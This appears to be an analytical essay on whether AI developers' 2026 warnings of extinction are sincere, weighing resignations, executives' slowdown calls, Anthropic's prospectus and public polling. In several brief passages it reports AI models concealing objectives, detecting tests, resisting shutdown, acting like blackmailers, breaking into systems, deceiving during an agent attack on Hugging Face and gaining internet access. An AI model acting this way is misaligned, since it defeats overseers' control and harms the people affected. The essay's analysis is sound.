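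The value of this inside knowledge depends on what the insider is talking about. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company has been able to observe these things, and outsiders mostly haven't. A prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years depends much more on general arguments about how future systems will behave, which an outsider can assess about as well as an employee can. A listener can reasonably believe the company's reports and still doubt the prediction. Even the reports may become less reliable, since Anthropic also warned, according to Nolan, that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned with human intentions.

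People who changed their minds after gaining access would help separate knowledge from selection. If someone joined a developer expecting ordinary software and became frightened by what the unreleased models did, their earlier beliefs could not explain any warning they gave. A safety researcher who arrived frightened, saw the same models and left reassured would be just as informative.

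## What have warnings cost AI developers and their staff, and who heard them?

Listeners can't observe whether a developer believes its own warnings, but they can find out what the speaker lost by giving a warning and whom the speaker was addressing. A loss is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it and someone who didn't believe the warning wouldn't have accepted it. An unexpected loss doesn't show what the speaker was willing to give up.

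### Three people who left

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks. He put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). At 75, he had little career left to lose. His resignation mattered mainly because an employer's interests could no longer explain what he said.

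Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his vested equity, which made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the equity after the threat became public, and he kept it. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

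Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their first shares vest, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months. Even a small holding could have been worth a lot, since State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

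Coxon could have waited until November, collected his shares and published the same message, and he would have had good reason to do so if he only wanted attention. Someone who left early just because he disliked the job would probably have moved to another AI company, but State of AI reports that Coxon left the industry.

He still owns equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which is true. But he would gain money from a warning that made every leading AI company look more valuable, and lose money from one that led to a ban. His equity therefore gives listeners no clear reason to think he exaggerated or held back.

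Coxon also became famous. His thread had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He had little reason to expect this. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril, his post got about a million views. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's much larger audience to timing, and points out that its size doesn't make his claim any more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

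Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was frightened, mostly about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. He did report some first-hand observations, such as models detecting when they were being tested. His prediction of catastrophe goes well beyond these observations, and his sacrifice does not make it more accurate.

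One costly resignation is also weak evidence about what other employees believe. If each of a company's 4,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of resigning in alarm in a given year, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Coxon claimed to be describing a belief that people throughout the industry hold, so listeners needed to hear from his colleagues to judge that claim.

### The colleagues who stayed

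Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced models, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees are generally the most worried. Both replies appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Lichtenberg reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

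Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and any shares that came with them, so their statements cost them less than Coxon's cost him. They also had more to gain if fear was good marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how many people read Hubinger's post, published a few weeks before the share sale, as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing. Nobody could have known in early September whether the post would raise or lower the share price.

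But fear marketing explains only Hubinger's claim that AI could kill everyone, which implies that Anthropic's technology is powerful. He also admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, which implies that Anthropic can't control what it is trying to build. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, so this admission undermines the company's sales pitch.

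State of AI argues that no underwriter would want such a headline just before a share sale, and that companies normally spend money to suppress one. This is a guess about what bankers want, but it fits the company's response. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* shows Anthropic stressing its protections, whereas Hubinger had stressed the lack of a plan. Marks, who said he was speaking in a personal capacity, also named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going, which a publicist would have had no reason to add.

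Both men may still have felt fairly safe. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low, so he gave customers no reason to stop using them. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about extinction. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and an employee risks little by signing a letter that the bosses have signed too.

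Staff who stay and criticize also put the value of their colleagues' shares at risk. In the tuition experiments, people read a speaker's message more closely when it went against a group's interest, but they trusted the speaker only slightly more. The reaction to Hubinger's post was similarly divided.

### Executives who call for a slowdown

OpenAI's leaders had started to warn before Coxon resigned. Two days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) had already covered the story in the trade press, so Pachocki can't have been reacting to the uproar over Coxon.

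Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did, but the other two depended on other companies and governments.

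A promise to slow down if everyone else does has a low expected cost when the others probably won't. If a joint slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and the company sees a 5% chance of an agreement, the offer has an expected cost of $500 million. A company that cared nothing about the danger would still make the offer if looking responsible was worth more than that. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the cost to Anthropic may be even smaller.

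The offer was not new either. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed, days after filing confidentially to go public. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the company's prospectus, where it accepts the outside evaluators but won't slow down alone.

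Anthropic's refusal to pause alone doesn't prove that it is insincere. A company that sincerely fears AI could also refuse, if it believes that less careful competitors would overtake it. Sincere and insincere companies would both offer to pause conditionally and refuse to pause unconditionally, so neither decision helps a listener tell them apart.

The outside evaluators are more informative, although they attracted much less attention than the swarm of agents. Their job is to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. A company that keeps its commitments loses some privacy by letting them in, while one that cuts corners risks exposure. As with Spence's degree, the burden is greater for the company that lacks the quality being signaled. Within hours, Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in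 AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both promises will become good evidence only once the evaluators are at work and free to publish bad news.

Critics saw a different motive in the essay. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Elon Musk, a competitor, wrote that Amodei was right. His support is less unexpected than a rival's would normally be, because Anthropic rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from his company and a developer that is behind benefits when the leaders slow down.

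Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but not stop. He wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This commits OpenAI to very little, since nobody outside the company knows how fast it could otherwise go. He was more specific in an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. He also needed to repair OpenAI's reputation after the attack on Hugging Face.

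### A lawsuit, a pause and a refusal

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei's essay had already acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and he had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law.

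The suit counts as a cost, but the subscribers who brought it argue that a slowdown would benefit the companies. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less while customers keep paying. The subscribers are in effect accusing the companies of the self-interest that Palihapitiya suspected, and their allegation remains unproven. The companies may have thought that rules that suited them were well worth the risk of a lawsuit.

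OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August, it had announced a two-week pause of some training and said it would slow development of its Astra model because of concerns about cybersecurity. Idle researchers and computers are expensive, and OpenAI knew this when it stopped. Altman had told Fortune days earlier that the company must be willing to pause, and acting on this made his words more credible.

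The pause lasted only eleven days, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. A company that didn't fear human extinction might also stop work after a security failure, to avoid a lawsuit or another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought its unreleased models were unsafe to run under the existing safeguards, but much weaker evidence about what its leaders think AI will do to humanity.

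Anthropic faced the clearest political penalty of 2026 for refusing to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because those purposes would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

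An insincere company could easily have given way, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic cares about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a company could take the same stand without believing that AI might cause extinction. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic's general warnings have hurt it. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes how the White House later shut down the company's flagship models, and treats this as a case of the warnings being used against the company. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) had already noted that Anthropic's efforts on regulation might help it recruit safety researchers but would not win it friends in Trump's Washington.

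### What investors read

If talk of extinction sells shares, we might expect to find it in a prospectus. Anthropic's became public on 26 October, and most coverage focused on the length of its risk section. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares that section with those of other technology companies. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to warn of human extinction, used 50,400. The length of a risk section may therefore mainly reflect how careful a company's lawyers are.

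ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the key sentence in full. In it, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers did not take appropriate precautions. Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

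| | Hubinger in September | Prospectus in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the belief | "We" | Unnamed people inside and outside the company |
| Probability | More than 10% | None given |
| Time | Within a decade | None given |
| Precautions | No plan yet for superintelligence | Danger arises if precautions are inadequate; existing safeguards are incomplete |

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal business. State of AI had predicted in September that lawyers would recast the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and liability. Much of the risk section does this. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends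 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic gave investors a detailed account of its models' recent misbehaviour but was vague about where it might lead. According to Mills, it disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The law may explain why the company was less specific about the future, since executives can verify an incident but could be sued over an estimate of the chance of extinction.

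The cautious wording counts against the idea that Anthropic uses warnings of extinction to attract investors, because the company toned down the danger in the document investors were most likely to consult. Someone who thinks the warnings are hype could answer that the company didn't need to repeat them there, since investors had spent September reading about them in the news.

Amodei's essay and the prospectus also differ on AI that improves itself. In September he told the public that developers must pursue it very carefully, if at all. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Both statements could be sincere if Amodei regrets a race that he feels unable to leave. But each is what its audience would like to hear, so a listener should suspect reporting bias in at least one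 of them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold about $81 billion of them, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The day before, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

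Only a company with a record of warnings can face this particular charge of hypocrisy. Its warnings give critics a standard to judge it by, which is more dangerous for a developer that does not intend to meet it. Anthropic could have foreseen some criticism of this kind, because people had accused it of hypocrisy for years. But the statement did not visibly deter investors, and the shares rose 17% on the first day.

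Anthropic had been worth $965 billion in June, so its value rose steeply while its warnings became more urgent. Doom marketing could explain this, but so could rapid improvement in the models, which would attract investors and frighten researchers at the same time. Neither Amodei nor Hubinger could have known in September what the share price would be.

### What legislators heard, and what colleagues hear

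Anthropic's executives followed Amodei's essay with specific requests to the government. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow the government to block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the best chips to China. The testing law would bind Anthropic itself, so it would be a greater burden on the company than the chip ban, which would mainly hold back foreign competitors.

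It's harder to find out what companies say to officials in private. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets government officials. Samin provides no record of these meetings and tells readers to ask the officials. The alleged behaviour does resemble Altman's in 2023, when Altman left extinction out of his testimony to Congress.

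Coxon's resignation seems to have affected legislators more than years of warnings from executives. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing blindly to build a "death machine". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the AI labs were already in "full panic" about public opinion, and that they most feared both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. If so, their executives had a strong reason to sound calmer than they were.

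Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the reporting bias is towards reassurance. The charge of hype would require the opposite bias, with executives exaggerating in public a danger that they take less seriously in private.

A listener who accepts Coxon's account should adjust public warnings upwards, much as the students in the used-car experiments raised the estimates given by a buyer's friend. If an executive tells reporters that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and tells colleagues it is 20%, the higher figure is the better guide to what the executive believes. If Samin is also right, executives sound most frightened among colleagues, less so in the press and least so with officials. They would then sound less alarmed the more power their listeners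 had to regulate them, which is the opposite of what people who suspect a plan to capture the regulators would predict.

However, an executive who understates a fear in public may still be marketing. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 20% might say 10% because that sounds impressive without scaring customers away.

People have an audience in private conversations too. An employee at a company full of people who worry about extinction may gain respect by sounding worried, and may hesitate to say that the whole idea seems far-fetched. What colleagues tell each other over lunch is less guarded than an interview but more guarded than a private diary.

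All of this rests on the testimony of insiders. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, though he had previously worked at OpenAI. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned supports him, and Axios' reporters write that the dozens of people they talked to inside the companies sounded increasingly "spooked". These people know one another and share many opinions, and those who spoke to Axios knew they were speaking to journalists. Emails or meeting notes from before September would be better evidence, because nobody wrote them to settle this argument.

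| Act | Cost, and whether the speaker could foresee it | Possible gain | Audience | What it shows about sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, 2023 | A job late in his career; foreseeable | Freedom to speak; attention | Press and public | Fairly good evidence, mainly because he had no employer to please |
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's agreement, 2024 | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth, but kept it | Freedom to criticize | OpenAI, then the public | Strong evidence, because he expected the loss |
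| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares and a career in AI; foreseeable | Fame he had little reason to expect; unclear effect on his OpenAI equity | Public | Strong evidence that he is afraid |
| Hubinger and Marks agree with him and stay | Possible harm to their standing and shares; size unknown | Higher share price if fear sells | Public | Moderate evidence; strongest for the admission that there is no plan |
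| Altman supports a slower pace, September 2026 | Little by itself; some legal risk | Repair of OpenAI's reputation | Press and public | Weak evidence until he acted on it |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Outside evaluators; legal risk he had foreseen; the rest depends on others | Favourable rules; a reputation for responsibility | Public and governments | Weak evidence for the conditional offer, better for the evaluators if they can report freely |
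| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September to 1 October | Eleven days of work on its best models; foreseeable | Avoids another incident; earns trust | Staff, regulators and the public | Good evidence of concern about its current safeguards, weak evidence about extinction |
| Anthropic refuses some military uses, 2026 | Federal business and a security designation; partly foreseeable | Support from customers and staff who agree | US government | Strong evidence about surveillance and weapons, little about extinction |
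| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Possible loss of investors; the law required disclosure | Protection from lawsuits | Investors | Weak evidence of sincerity; the mild wording also counts against hype |

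## Does the public believe the developers' warnings?

Few people will read Anthropic's prospectus or work out what Jacob Coxon gave up by leaving the company. Most form their opinion of the warnings from the news, and several polling organizations asked about those opinions in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. The answers are easy to confuse, because someone can think that Dario Amodei means what he says but also doubt that AI will kill anybody and distrust Anthropic. None of those opinions shows whether hearing Amodei changed that person's view of AI.

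### Do people think the speakers are sincere?

A Politico poll asked directly whether AI leaders' warnings are sincere. The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of them thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither answer.

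People who thought the leaders were sincere outnumbered those who suspected marketing by about two to one, a gap too large to be due to sampling error. Public First's margin of error of 2.2 points is probably a little too small, because it doesn't allow for the weighting of its 2,064 responses. CBS News (2026) surveyed the same number of people in May and gave a margin of 2.7 points, which does allow for weighting.

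A respondent could have agreed with both answers, because a chief executive can be frightened and also notice that fear impresses investors. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the second answer a "marketing stunt", which suggests that the leaders don't believe what they are saying. Some of the 26% may have meant that, but others may have meant only that the leaders are making use of a real fear.

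People who chose the first answer did not think the leaders had a reporting bias, but they could still have suspected a knowledge bias. They may have thought that someone who has discussed "p(doom)" with friends for years is sincere but wrong.

### Do people think the danger is real?

In the same poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to about two thirds. According to Landymore, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

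While 63% saw at least a moderate risk, only about half thought the leaders were sincere, so at least roughly 13% must have seen a danger without saying that the leaders believed in it. More people suspected marketing than dismissed the risk, so at least a few suspected marketing without dismissing the risk. Their views were consistent, because a self-interested warning is not evidence of safety.

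Other pollsters also found that most Americans were concerned about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the month, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

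The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June. Only 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct.

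People may also be worried about something other than what the developers warn of. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes concern in both parties about jobs, which would be reason enough to want AI to develop more slowly. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

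In Jain's survey, some of these beliefs also mattered little to the people who held them. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off the list. More than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction therefore thought at least two other issues were more important. About two thirds of the voters who did name AI did not think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons for naming it. Some voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that politicians can prevent it. Others may have given the pollster an answer that they had never thought about before and would not act on.

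### How much of the concern came before these warnings?

YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race, so its polls can show changes in opinion that a single poll can't. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults gave the most concerned answer and 27% gave the next, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). In November, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). Nearly half of Americans were therefore already concerned three years before Coxon resigned.

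Geoffrey Hinton left Google between those two surveys, in May 2023. The November figure was slightly lower than the April one, which suggests that his resignation did not frighten the public in a lasting way, although other events that year could have hidden an effect. The April survey also doesn't show what people thought before hearing any warnings, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman had been giving them since at least 2015.

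Since 2023, concern has grown among American liberals but not conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

YouGov (2025) had already found more concern among Americans as a whole than in March 2025, so part of the increase came before the warnings of 2026. The same executives were warning liberals and conservatives throughout, so if their warnings caused the rise, they persuaded only liberals. Conservatives had also heard President Trump play down the danger, and partisans tend to believe speakers from their own side, as the students did in Baum and Groeling's experiment on President Bush. Liberals may equally have turned against AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, and then become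 more willing to believe any bad news about it.

The political gap was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Equal shares of the two groups chose "almost certain". The gap was much wider in a YouGov survey for The Economist a few days later. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. That question covered all of AI's risks, so Republicans may differ from Democrats less about extinction than about the other risks.

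People's own experience of AI could also matter. In an earlier survey, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users also worried more about some other threats, but the two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. They may have been impressed by what the tools could do. They may also be younger or follow technology news more closely, and so would have heard more warnings than non-users.

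Quinnipiac's polls are the closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after September. In its September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, hardly changed since March. Half a year of warnings, resignations and security incidents apparently had little effect on this opinion. But the figure doesn't rule out an effect on beliefs about catastrophe, because someone who became frightened of extinction in September might still find a chatbot useful every day.

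### Do people trust the companies?

People who think AI company leaders are sincere often don't trust them. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in these leaders and 21% had some, while 29% didn't have much and 45% had none. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. If both results hold for the same population, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings but don't trust them.

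People can reasonably take a developer's warning seriously and still distrust the developer. An executive who says his technology might kill everyone but keeps building it gives listeners a reason to believe the danger is serious and a reason to doubt his judgment or his concern for them. A sincere warning could therefore make people trust a company less.

However, most of the distrust is older than the September warnings. In the May poll by CBS News, 78% of Americans said AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and science, so about half of the public or more sees mixed motives. These people might have found it hard to choose between genuine belief and marketing in Politico's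 poll.

Trust has not risen while the companies' leaders have been warning people, although the longer trend is less clear. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. The fall was sharpest among adults under 30. Gallup asked about businesses in general, including banks and shops that use AI without developing it, so the figures may be a poor measure of trust in Anthropic or OpenAI.

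TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported in August that young people were also suspicious of leading AI figures, and that nearly half expected AI to hurt their careers. They trust some leaders more than others, according to a CNBC poll about nine named executives covered in TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Questions about "the leaders of AI companies" don't measure these differences, and they group executives who warn of catastrophe with others who have called such fears exaggerated.

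People who distrust a company may believe its chief executive's warning because it surprises them, or they may suspect a motive behind it. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers have to vary what people know about the speaker and see whether their beliefs change.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The research company Engagious tested warnings on small groups of Americans before Coxon resigned, and *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, to find a message that would win support for AI regulation.

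The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that supply the technology, had warned of them. This argument relies on speakers who seem to be arguing against their own interest. Liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and Engagious concluded that the script had failed to make a plausible case for catastrophic risk.

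In the second round, Engagious left out the three executives and described the attack on Hugging Face, including the OpenAI model's deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

An incident has an advantage over a warning, because listeners can think about what the model did without first deciding what Altman wants. But the comparison is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and gives no scores or group sizes. In the new script, Engagious also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. Either change could have made the audience more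 receptive.

Even a perfect version of this test would only compare a warning with an event. It could not show whether people believe Altman more than they would believe a university scientist, or whether they would believe him more if they thought the warning had cost him money.

In the CBS poll, 86% of liberals said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, compared with 75% of conservatives. Liberals were more suspicious of the companies but found their leaders' warnings more convincing. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory could explain this, since people who expect greed should be more surprised by a warning. A simpler explanation is that liberals were already more worried about AI and liked the conclusion. Conservatives in the focus groups distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation only grudgingly, so they had a reason to resist an argument that led to it.

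Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious thought the script's arguments were weak, so the result doesn't show that people reject good news about AI because they expect it from the industry.

In the first round, participants supported six policies, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that people believe the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival.

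Opinions about a slowdown are similarly hard to interpret. In Politico's poll, 48% of people said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Amodei and Altman had recently called for a slowdown, but the polls don't show whether their calls influenced people's answers.

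### An experiment that would isolate the speaker's interest

None of these polls or focus groups isolates the effect of arguing against interest. An experiment could do so by giving people the same warning and randomly varying what they are told about how the speaker stands to gain or lose from it.

Suppose three groups of participants read a short statement in which the chief executive of a fictional AI company gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. The first group learns that he expected the statement to cost him most of his fortune, and that it did. The second learns that he expected it to double his fortune, and that it did. The third learns nothing about his money, and a control group reads no statement. The executive has to expect the result in both versions because a loss counts as a sacrifice only if he foresaw it.

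Participants who read that a warning cost an executive his fortune may also become more worried because they infer that investors found the danger credible. The researchers could check this by adding three groups who read a reassuring statement from the same man, with the same information about his money. A reassurance that loses him money should leave people less worried than a profitable one if they respond to arguing against interest, but more worried if the lost fortune itself frightens them. Wood used a similar reversal by having Jim H. argue both for and against restrictions.

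After reading, participants would estimate the probability of extinction from 0 to 100%. They would also rate whether the executive believes what he said, whether he would hold that opinion whatever the evidence, and how far they trust his company. Half would estimate the probability first and half would rate the executive first, to test whether one answer influences the other. Another group would predict what he would say before reading it, to confirm that the statement against his interests was the unexpected one.

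The separate measures would make several different results meaningful.

| Effect of learning that the warning was costly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The executive seems more sincere, and people think extinction more probable | The sequence in the 1978 theory holds for AI warnings |
| The executive seems more sincere, but people's estimates stay the same | People think he is honest but biased, or no better informed than they are |
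| People think extinction more probable, but he seems no more sincere | The loss affects belief in some other way, which the reassuring statements should reveal |
| Nothing changes | People doubt the story about his money, or his motives don't matter to them |

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, the most that surprise could have added to Jim H.'s persuasiveness, requires about 141 people per group. But effects on opinions about the subject are smaller than effects on judgments of the speaker, and detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,570 people per group, or about 11,000 for all seven groups. With 150 people per group,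 researchers might find that a costly warning seems more sincere, miss a small change in belief, and wrongly conclude that sincerity doesn't influence belief.

Using a fictional executive makes for a clean comparison, but people already have opinions about the real ones. A second version could tell some participants that Coxon left Anthropic before his first shares vested, and others that he still owns equity in OpenAI. Both facts are true, so nobody would be deceived, and each suggests a different motive. Another group could read about the attack on Hugging Face with no warning from anyone, which would allow a randomized test of Engagious's comparison between speakers and events. The researchers should ask everyone for a new estimate a few weeks later, because the Republican senator's correction of the death panel rumour had lost much of its effect after about a week.
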